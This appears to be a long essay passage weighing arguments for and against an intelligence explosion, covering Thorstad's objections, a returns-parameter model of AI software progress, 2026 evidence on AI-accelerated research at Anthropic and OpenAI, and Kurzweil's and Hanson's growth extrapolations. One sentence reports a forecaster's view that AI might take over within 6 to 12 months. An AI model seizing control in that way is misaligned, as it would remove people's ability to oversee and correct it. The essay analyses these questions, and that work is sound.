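Thorstad turned such doubts into five objections to the growth that a singularity requires. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, that good ideas become harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, that resources and physical laws limit growth, and that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

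Thorstad's objection about ideas is the same as Hanson's, but with better data. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while the growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

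Moore's law is the most relevant case. Thorstad cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. To keep chips improving at the same pace, companies had to put in far more people and money, increasing their research effort eighteen-fold, or by about 7 per cent a year.

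Thorstad expects AI research to go the same way, even if machines do it. He grants that machines would cope better with one cause of the difficulty, the amount that researchers must learn before they can contribute. But he thinks the fishing-out of easy ideas depends on the problem being studied, not on who studies it, so a new kind of researcher can't prevent it.

He is probably right about that, but progress slows only if the difficulty of further improvements grows faster than the supply of researchers, and self-improving machines would increase that supply.

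### The returns parameter

Economists have a simple model for comparing the two. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *L* the amount of research labour that goes into improving it:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *b*) × *L*^*a*

The number *a* measures how much extra labour helps. If *a* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. *a* is lower if researchers duplicate or hinder one another's work. The number *b* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If *b* is 0, a fixed number of researchers can improve the software by the same percentage every year. If *b* is above 0, that percentage falls as the software gets better.

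Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and that software twice as good lets those computers do twice as much research. Then *L* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *L* gives d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 + *a* − *b*), which is the feedback equation with *p* = 1 + *a* − *b*.

The returns parameter, *r* = *a*/*b*, is the number of times the software doubles in quality when cumulative research input doubles. *p* is above 1 exactly when *a* is greater than *b*, and so exactly when *r* is above 1.

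Suppose that *a* = 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes a year. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling requires four times as much research as the one before, but the machines can do only twice as much research per year, so the second doubling takes two years and the third takes four. If *r* is 2, each doubling requires about 1.4 times as much research, while the machines' capacity still doubles, so the second doubling takes about eight and a half months and the third takes six.

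| *r* | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the first three doublings (years) | Time for ten doublings, a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 1, 2, 4 | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 1, 1.2, 1.4 | 25 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 1, 1, 1 | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 1.7 times | 1, 0.9, 0.8 | 5.8 years |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 1, 0.7, 0.5 | 3.3 years |

Ideas get harder to find in every row of this table, including the rows where progress accelerates. Diminishing returns are therefore compatible with an explosion, and anyone arguing against one has to show that returns diminish steeply enough to prevent it.

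Moore's law, the standard example of diminishing returns, illustrates the difference. If chips doubled in density every two years from 1971 to 2014, they doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. That gives an *r* of about 5. If chips could have designed and built their successors by themselves, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, the process would have exploded despite the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity.

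The same arithmetic applies to Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom. One of Bostrom's models reaches infinite intelligence after 18 months because Bostrom assumes that machines get easier to improve as they improve. He bases this assumption on Moore's law, supposing that computers doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad correctly objects that the effort was far from constant, but fixing this mistake lowers *p* only from 2 to about 1.8, which still gives an explosion. Thorstad's stronger objection is that transistor counts don't measure intelligence, so the history of chips cannot show how fast intelligence would grow.

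### Estimates for AI software

The important figure is *r* for AI software, and nobody knows it well. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate it by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They measure efficiency by how much computation it takes to train a system to a given level. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that efficiency in the main stage of training tripled every year. Staff numbers and computing power at the leading companies also roughly tripled each year. The two rates are roughly equal, so *r* is about 1, which is the boundary.

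That result is less informative than it looks, because other estimates of software progress put *r* both below and above 1. If research effort triples every year and efficiency grows 2.5-fold, the rate Hans Gundlach and colleagues found for the largest systems, *r* is about 0.8. If efficiency grows tenfold, which is Ho's 2026 estimate for all stages of training together, *r* is about 2.1. Effort is also hard to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to its own coding assistants had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that counts as research labour, effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, and *r* is lower.

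Forethought, a non-profit research group, has studied this question as a "software intelligence explosion", meaning one that needs better programs but no additional chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2025 report for Forethought by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson and an earlier survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho reached a similar result, that software progress would gradually slow if research effort stayed fixed. In the model, this means *b* is above 0, so an acceleration would need feedback from the machines' own work.

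The condition that *r* must be above 1 applies when machines do all the research. Today research still depends on people and experiments, so better software increases research effort by less. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply *r* by two more numbers: how much an AI system's abilities improve with better software, and how much those abilities add to research effort. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. If the product of the three numbers is above 1, progress accelerates even when nobody adds people or chips.

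They assume *r* is 1 and take the second number from data on past models. With these values, the loop sustains itself if one more point on the index makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scored one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

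Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well below 15 per cent, and Cunningham and colleagues think the employees' fourfold figure is very likely too high.

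A lower estimate of the productivity gain would widen the gap. Technical workers in another survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, that is only 2 to 4 per cent a point, so the feedback would have to be roughly three and a half to seven times as strong. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the novelist and technology forecaster Ramez Naam similarly thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

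But the 15 per cent threshold depends on *r*. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year while effort triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and Anthropic's survey would put the company past it. The average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation is good evidence that feedback was fairly weak on average from early 2025 to mid-2026, but it is little help in predicting 2027.

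### Whether scarce computing power stops the loop

Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks relies on the mathematical fact that the parts of a process that can't be sped up limit the speed of the whole. If engineers can make nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps as fast as they like but can't speed up the rest, the whole algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. He thinks it implausible that self-improving machines could remove every bottleneck at once.

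The most likely bottleneck in AI research is computing power for experiments. Researchers test most ideas by training a model, and Epoch AI estimated that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work besides the final training of released models. If a project takes five weeks of thinking and programming and five weeks of running experiments, machines that did the thinking and programming instantly would still need five weeks for the experiments, so the project would go only twice as fast.

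A defender of the explosion can answer that better researchers might choose more promising experiments, stop the failures earlier, or write code that gets more out of every chip. The disagreement is about how well thinking can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 by studying the choices AI companies made as the relative prices of labour and computing changed. If companies can easily swap one for the other, they should buy less computing when it becomes relatively expensive. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive and propose a direct test in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, though they acknowledge that it would be expensive.

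Another problem is that many advances help only when companies train larger models. Gundlach and colleagues found that software efficiency had improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest systems but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the stock of chips stopped growing, machines might keep inventing better methods but lack the computing power to use them. Cunningham and colleagues mention a less gloomy explanation. Companies have been expanding their computing power for years, so they have looked for methods that work at large scale and had little reason to look for others. If chips were scarce, researchers might find methods that work at smaller scale.

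Data could also run short. Some researchers attribute most progress in AI software to better training data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how companies get around the problem in mathematics and programming. A model can generate many problems and solutions, and a checker keeps the correct ones. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours this way, by playing against itself. Such data is harder to produce for work that nobody can check quickly.

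A bottleneck of this kind would allow a narrow explosion, since the loop needs only the abilities that improve AI software. According to *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), almost the default story of AI progress is that general superintelligence will follow shortly after AI research is automated. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration in the narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than one in all the abilities that matter to the economy. They add that progress might spill over to other abilities, for instance if a narrow system discovered how to make models learn from much less data.

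### A million researchers

Machines could also make up for harder problems by their numbers. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson says that perhaps only a few dozen top researchers produce the biggest innovations in AI today. If a company's AI systems matched those researchers, it could run thousands or millions of copies.

How much this helps depends on *a*, the effect of extra labour. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra labour helps much less than forecasters have assumed. In the experiments he reviews, running many AI agents in parallel solves many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. If Naam is right, *a* is small, which makes *r* small too. He says that there is less experimental data than he would like, and his charts extrapolate from about a hundred agents to a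 billion. In a prominent case that counts against his view, many people credit a large swarm of agents with the proof that OpenAI reported in 2026 for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

### Physical limits

The next objection is that growth eventually meets physical limits. Thorstad again uses Moore's law as the example. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they use too much power, and a new factory costs billions of dollars.

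Everyone in the debate accepts that there are limits, but that doesn't show the limits are close. Limits on transistor density also matter less than they seem to, because a company that can't get denser chips can buy more of them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's computing capacity for AI doubles every seven months. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes how this growth could continue. A chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of an office employee might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, which would pay for more chips. This second feedback loop would be slower than the one in software because it requires building factories.

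*75x more capable than the best human human at AI research* predicts an intelligence explosion by extending present trends. The essay multiplies yearly growth of 5 times in training computation by 3 times in software efficiency and 3 times in improvements after training, which gives a combined gain of about 45 times a year. This forecast requires companies to keep buying five times as much computing power every year, so it is exposed to Thorstad's objection about resources in a way that a pure software explosion is not.

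### What computing power buys

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. Neil Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, Thorstad says, computers would now be 33 million times more intelligent than they were fifty years ago, which he finds implausible.

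This is very close to Murphy's Counterpoint, the rule that Vinge imagined in 1998. The Epoch index follows the same pattern. On the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, each tenfold increase in training computation adds about 15 points to the index, whatever the starting level.

However, a straight line on one scale may be an exponential on another. In chess, for example, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. Thorstad asks defenders of the singularity for a plausible measure that has grown exponentially. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, now estimates one candidate, a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given success rate. Naam reports Epoch AI's rule of thumb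 that the horizon doubles with every five points on the index. Ten times as much computation would then make the horizon about eight times as long, which is nearly proportional.

The feedback loop depends on how much research the machines can do, not on whether a longer horizon means proportionately more intelligence, which is open to argument. If each additional point on the index added 15 per cent to research effort, the loop would sustain itself even though steady gains in points required exponentially growing computation. But if the benefit of each point shrank, the slow growth in points would become a serious obstacle.

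Vinge thought engineers might never master the complexity of large programs. In that case the loop would never begin, because without human-level software no machine could take over the work of design, however fast its hardware. Chislenko raised the same worry. He wrote that if engineers can imitate a small insect today and have computers a million times faster in forty years, they will get a lot of very fast insects.

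Hanson thought Vinge was too pessimistic. Each person can handle only so much complexity, but groups already manage systems that none of their members fully understands. Engineers have since got around part of the problem by training large neural networks whose inner workings they do not design in detail. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model could work on tasks that take people at least 16 hours. Software is no longer at the level of fast insects. Vinge's scenario could still come true in a milder form if researchers find that some necessary ability, such as learning reliably from experience, does not come from making models larger.

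### Extraordinary evidence

Thorstad's most general objection is that anyone who claims machines will soon surpass people by as much as people surpass mice bears a heavy burden of proof. The claim is extraordinary, he argues, so its defenders need many excellent reasons, not a few suggestive ones. He applies this to Chalmers, whose main evidence that smarter designers make proportionately better machines is the difference between Turing and an average person. That is one observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Thorstad adds that many people may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer.

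The best reply is to make the claim less extraordinary. Thousandfold gains are not rare in computing. By Thorstad's own figures, transistor counts grew 33 million-fold, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. A defender can also leave "intelligence" out of the argument and predict only that machines will do vastly more research than people. That prediction is easier to support, and such machines could still transform the world. Thorstad could fairly answer that the past gains took decades or needed rapidly growing investment.

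Thorstad has softened his conclusion a little. The abstract of his 2022 draft called the growth assumptions behind the singularity "implausible", and in the accepted version he calls them "undersupported". That word fits his arguments better, since they show that philosophers had not made the case for an intelligence explosion, but show much less clearly that one will not happen.

### Evidence from inside the laboratories

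In 2026 AI companies began to publish figures on how much their own systems contribute to research. This gave the debate evidence that neither Thorstad nor the symposium's participants had. Most of these figures come from the companies themselves, which have an interest in how fast people think they are progressing.

OpenAI recorded how often its models completed research tasks without human help and sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. Naam reports that the models succeeded on 86 per cent of tasks that would take less than 15 minutes, and he estimates that the rate fell to 80 per cent for tasks of about 15 minutes. July's results were no better than the average for the first seven months of the year. On METR's test tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 per cent success rate at a task length of three hours. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than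 the tests suggest. He acknowledges that the tasks were different, and a researcher might also step in to save time when the model would have succeeded alone. Still, a self-improving system would have to complete a long series of such tasks without help, over weeks or months.

Anthropic's figures look more impressive. Naam describes a graph from the company that shows Claude leading or collaborating on more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks, but he points out that it shows none that Claude completed autonomously. Cunningham and colleagues cite another Anthropic measure, which compares Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better than the researchers about half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time.

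These figures measure how much work AI does, but not how much faster the company's models improve as a result. In November 2026 METR published the most direct study of that question so far. Its researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff, and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main conclusion that, on well-defined tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

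The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which progress since October 2025 ran at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of it. On a simple reading, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

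Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. If people were twelve times as productive but the company's models improved only twice as fast, most of the productivity gain did not speed up the models' improvement. Bottlenecks would explain the difference, and so would exaggerated answers.

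METR also reported no evidence of bottlenecks in software, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months. This is only weak evidence against Thorstad's objection in the short run, because METR's researchers had changed their minds about bottlenecks several times during the study and had no confidence in the conclusion. They also warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

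Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to measure.

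The report nevertheless weakens one of the sceptics' arguments. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith reports that Naam argued in September that there was no sign yet of faster progress. That was a reasonable reading of the public models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could suggest one step up with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but says that the unreleased models rule this out. Anthropic's own estimate had been at least 1.5 times in September and then about 1.7 times, before METR included the newest internal models.

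Smith also describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of it cost more than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. By contrast, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles the mathematics that machines have suddenly become so good at. Both, he says, offer many easy gains to a tireless worker. Those gains may well bring rapid progress for a while, but they are also why Hanson expects progress to slow down.

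Several forecasters brought their dates forward after METR's report. Among them was Christiano, who had in 2018 forecast a slow takeoff. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he now thought AI was on course for very rapid progress and might take over within 6 to 12 months. His 2018 forecast was about economic output, so it does not strictly contradict his later view, but he evidently came to expect much less time.

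A doubling of speed is compatible with both Hanson's view and Yudkowsky's. If AI has increased research effort once, progress should run faster for a time and then fall back towards its old rate as the easier improvements run out. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and expect one if AI helps with only some parts of the work. If the loop of AI improving AI sustains itself, progress should keep accelerating even after a company stops adding people and chips. The leading companies have been adding both very quickly, so nobody has yet been able to observe the loop running without such additions.

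## What long-run growth curves imply

Some forecasts of a singularity do not depend on machines that improve themselves. They extrapolate a curve that has already run through many different technologies. Kurzweil did this with the price of computing, and Hanson with the size of the world economy. Kurzweil found no break in his curve, even though he forecast a singularity. Hanson had criticised Vinge's case for sudden change, but he found that economic growth had already jumped twice and might soon jump again.

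### Kurzweil's smooth curve

Kurzweil (2004) argues in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* that each stage of evolution uses the more capable methods of the previous stage to create the next, so the rate of progress increases exponentially. He applies this law of accelerating returns to living things as well as to technology.

Kurzweil said in a 2005 talk that the rate of progress doubles about every ten years. According to the Long Now Foundation's (2005) summary, the next 90 years will therefore bring as much change as the last 10,000. Ninety years of such growth would bring something like 10,000 years of progress at today's rate, but the last 10,000 years brought far less than that because progress used to be much slower. If the rate has always doubled every ten years, all past progress adds up to only about 14 years at today's rate, and the next decade will match it. People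 in any earlier decade could have said the same about theirs. Under such a law, every generation would feel that it lives just before the great change, so the law can't be used to predict when the change will come.

Kurzweil based his dates on trends in computing. In his 2002 conversation with More, he estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He then extended a curve fitted to twentieth-century machines. On that curve, $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing power around 2023 and as much as ten billion brains' worth around 2049. He expected a machine to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both, by 2029. He put the singularity at around 2045.

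Kurzweil's growth curve has no sudden jump in 2045, with computing power per dollar growing 2.69-fold in the year before and 2.73-fold in the year after. He chose the date by judgement. He told More that passing the Turing test would not change human identity at once, because biotechnology, nanotechnology, brain research and other fields would need longer to mature. The essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. Even this needs no break in the trend, because a billionfold increase is about thirty doublings, which would take thirty years if intelligence doubled every year.

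Kurzweil's hardware forecast was too optimistic, though not absurdly so. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, a graphics card with a list price of $1,999. It does about 10^14 ordinary (32-bit) calculations a second and, by Nvidia's count, about 3.4 × 10^15 of the least precise kind used in AI. Per $1,000, the AI figure is about a twelfth of what Kurzweil expected for 2023, and the 32-bit figure is less than a three-hundredth. This puts the card roughly five to nine years behind his curve, without counting inflation or the price of the rest of the computer.

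Such a delay matters less than the uncertainty about the brain's computing power. Kurzweil pointed out that even if his estimate of that power were wrong by several orders of magnitude, the dates would move by relatively few years, because the curve is so steep. By his formula, a hundredfold error would shift the 2023 date by about six years.

The Turing-test forecast looks better, but the result depends on how the test is run. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported an experiment in which judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass by 2029, but their bet requires two-hour interviews, which give a judge far more time to find a weakness. Kurzweil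 has also predicted that by then an AI will do everything any human can do, a much stronger claim than that it will be able to hold a conversation.

### What a hardware forecast can show

Bostrom made a similar calculation a few years earlier but gave a range instead of a single figure. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), he counted the signals that pass between neurons and got about 10^17 operations a second. He took a much lower figure, 10^14, from Moravec, who had compared the retina with computer programs that also detect edges in images. Scaling that result up to the whole brain assumes that the rest of the brain is about as efficient as the retina.

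The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Assuming speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. He thought AI researchers might have to wait up to another ten years for machines that powerful.

Both forecasts came true. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14. The Summit supercomputer passed 10^17 in 2018. Bostrom had doubted that Moore's law could predict much beyond about 2012. For later dates, he thought, forecasters would have to study what was physically possible, which would not tell them when anyone would build it.

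Yet hardly anyone noticed when computers passed the lower estimate, and Bostrom wrote in the same postscript that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. He had made what he called a wild guess that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles for programmers to imitate them. In 2008 he added that he gave superintelligence less than a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2033. He had meant to present the case for an early arrival, without denying that there was a case against it.

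A correct hardware forecast shows when one obstacle to human-level AI will disappear. It is some evidence against the view that machines would never be powerful enough, but very little evidence about whether the change will be sudden. Suppose that programmers have human-level software ready when the hardware arrives, and that the software never improves. If hardware speed doubles every 18 months, the AI will think eight times as fast as at first after four and a half years, and a hundred times as fast after ten, which is a soft takeoff. If hardware improves at the same rate but the software comes twenty years late, people could run it on computers thousands of times more powerful than it needs, and the change might be very abrupt.

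Kurzweil knew that software was the weak point. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the power of processors at a given price doubled about every year. At those rates, over 21 years processors become two million times more powerful for the same price, but programmers become only eleven times as productive. He expected researchers to make up the difference by copying the brain's methods instead of having to invent their own. Software has caught up to a considerable extent, as he predicted, but by a different method. Developers reached today's language models mainly by training large neural networks on text, without a detailed model of the brain.

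### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's growth modes come from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), a study of the whole economy that he revised until the end of 2000. He used 54 estimates of world output, most of which the economic historian Brad DeLong had derived from population figures. Output can be estimated this way because people lived close to subsistence for most of history, so output rose roughly in line with population.

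The table gives the May 2000 revision's figures for the model Hanson preferred. He included the growth of animal brains as a possible earlier era, although brain size is not economic output.

| Era | Doubling time | When it began to dominate | Doublings during the era | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | About 16 | Unknown |
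| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 9.2 | About 140 times |

The date for industry looks odd because the model lets two eras overlap. Farming mostly replaced hunting, since both needed the same land and labour, and that change was sharp. Industry and farming complemented each other, so the second change was slow, and in the model the world was still in the middle of it in 2000. This is why the fitted doubling time for industry is 6.3 years, although the actual economy was taking about 15 years to double.

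To predict the next era, Hanson assumed it would speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones had. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups in the table gives doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67 million-fold in a year.

He was less sure when this would start. If the industrial era lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of brains did, it ends around 2072. Other ways of counting gave 2067, 2075 and 2120, as well as 1976 and 1996, which had already passed.

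The transition would be short. In Hanson's illustration, growth first becomes noticeably faster in 2041, when the rate rises by 6 per cent (from 4.7 to about 5 per cent a year, for example). By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years up to 2040. In 2000 he sent a summary of the paper to the Extropians list under the title *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson, 2000), and wrote that he was basically predicting a singularity.

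This is consistent with what he had said in the symposium, where he saw no reason to expect more acceleration than history already showed. His reading of history allows for a great deal of acceleration. He still disagreed with Vinge about the mechanism, and his transition takes about five years, not hours. But that is extremely abrupt compared with the Industrial Revolution, and most people living through such a transition would probably say that the world had changed suddenly.

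Hanson's jump does not need an intelligence explosion either. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he suggested that it could come from a cheap substitute for human labour, which would affect nearly everything because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. He thought the most likely substitute was a computer copy of a human brain. Companies could make such workers much faster than parents can raise children, and each worker would get cheaper as computers did. The copies would only have to be as intelligent as people.

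That explanation supports fast growth better than it supports a doubling every two weeks. A reader of Hanson's post *Testing My Growth Model*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, quoted a result from his separate model of an economy with machine intelligence, in which output doubles every 18 months. That would be astonishing, but it is about forty times slower than the extrapolated rate. Hanson did say in the growth-modes paper that such models might allow doubling times much shorter than a year.

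The magazine article also contains a slip that makes the jump look faster. Hanson starts from a doubling time of 15 years, speeds growth up 60 to 250 times, and gets a new doubling time of a week to a month. The correct result is about three weeks to three months. His range roughly fits a starting doubling time of 6.3 years, as in the earlier model, which the article does not mention.

### Curves that level off

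In the 1998 symposium, Chislenko argued that extrapolations of this kind tend to be most convincing when they are about to fail, because people pay most attention to whatever is growing most impressively, and that is often about to peak, as population growth had been. He thought that projecting a trend without analyzing what drives it was just a mental exercise.

The mathematics of S-curves supports him. Many things grow exponentially at first and then level off as they approach a ceiling. On the standard S-curve, the logistic, the absolute increase per year is greatest halfway to the ceiling, so the subject attracts the most attention when only one doubling remains. The slowdown is also hard to see in advance. When the quantity has reached a tenth of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate is still nine-tenths of its initial rate, and a forecaster with noisy data could easily mistake the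 curve for an exponential.

Population is the clearest example. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted past figures to a curve that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. But growth slowed, and there are now a little over eight billion people. Sandberg used population as his example in the symposium, saying that most models projected it would settle at about 11 billion within a century or so. Parents need fewer children when they expect them to survive and will have a pension. The old trend was real, but it depended on reasons for having children that later changed.

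Kurzweil accepts that every technology follows an S-curve. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argues that a method gives exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, and then a fundamentally different method takes over. Engineers made vacuum tubes smaller until they could shrink them no further, and then transistors replaced them. He counts integrated circuits, the chips Moore's law describes, as the fifth such method in computing. A series of S-curves, each starting as the last one flattens, can add up to a smooth exponential.

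This is a good reply to anyone who argues that computing must stall because transistors cannot get much smaller, but it does not show that a successor will always arrive on time. Sandberg imagined a case in which chips reached their limits around 2020 but their replacement was not ready until 2030. In the meantime, he suggested, companies might lose interest, write more efficient software or use many processors in parallel, and by 2030 the industry might no longer want the new chips. The AI industry has in fact relied heavily on parallel processors. The end of one trend therefore need not end progress, but it may change which curve a forecaster should follow.

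The whole series may also level off. Hanson observed that many processes grow much faster than the economy, but almost all of them slow down once the economy's size limits them. Spending on computers, for example, cannot grow faster than world output forever, because it would eventually equal all of world output. The rare exceptions are his growth modes, which speed up the whole economy.

Max More found Kurzweil's trends compelling but did not think they made the singularity inevitable. He told Kurzweil that the history of such claims since the Enlightenment had made him wary, especially when they named a date. His caution seems right, because a trend that has lasted a century is decent evidence for the next ten years but much weaker evidence for the next forty.

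If computing levels off before machines reach human-level intelligence, there may be no superintelligence. But a ceiling far above human level, such as one set by physics, would still allow a sudden break.

### Two jumps are not many

A different weakness of Hanson's argument is that it depends on very few cases. The economy has changed modes twice, or three times if the shift from brain growth to hunting counts. Hanson himself says in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that the causes of such changes can be counted on one hand. The evidence for the earliest era, before 10,000 BC, is also thin. There he relied on two population estimates, half a million people at one date and about ten thousand at another, more than a million years earlier.

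With so little data, the forecast depends heavily on the choice of model. Hanson also fitted a simpler model, which adds together four eras instead of blending three. The extra era, between farming and industry, has a doubling time of 58 years. This model fits almost as well as the one he preferred, with an average error of 1.8 per cent compared with 1.7 per cent. But it gives a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years, and a doubling every four years would hardly be sudden.

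His dates also changed. In June 1998, Hanson (1998) told the Extropians in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that a faster mode might begin within about 50 years. That same month, he used an investment model in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) and got roughly a century and a half. In the final version of the growth-modes paper, Hanson (2000) claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

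Hanson tested his models using only data up to 1900. The simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it actually grew 37-fold. The model he preferred predicted 22-fold growth because it placed the industrial transition forty years too late. He concluded that such models predict growth rates better than dates. But he chose both kinds of model after the century was over, so the success is less impressive than a real forecast would be.

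The years since 2000 are a fairer test of the preferred model, and it has not done well. When two eras contribute equally, as farming and industry should have done in 2020, its formula gives a growth rate equal to the average of their rates. That average is about 5.5 per cent a year, and the rate should still be rising, but the world economy has been growing at about 3 per cent. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* similarly finds that growth over the last half-century has lagged very significantly behind long-run extrapolations in general.

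Some writers doubt that there were separate eras at all. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the same history could show continuous acceleration, in which a larger economy grows faster. Hanson tried a curve of this type and rejected it because its average error was 10 per cent and it reached infinity in 2004. In the blog post he proposed another test. Many archaeologists once believed that human behaviour changed abruptly about 50,000 years ago. That would count against his model, in which growth accelerates smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was well established. He cited newer finds that suggested a gradual change.

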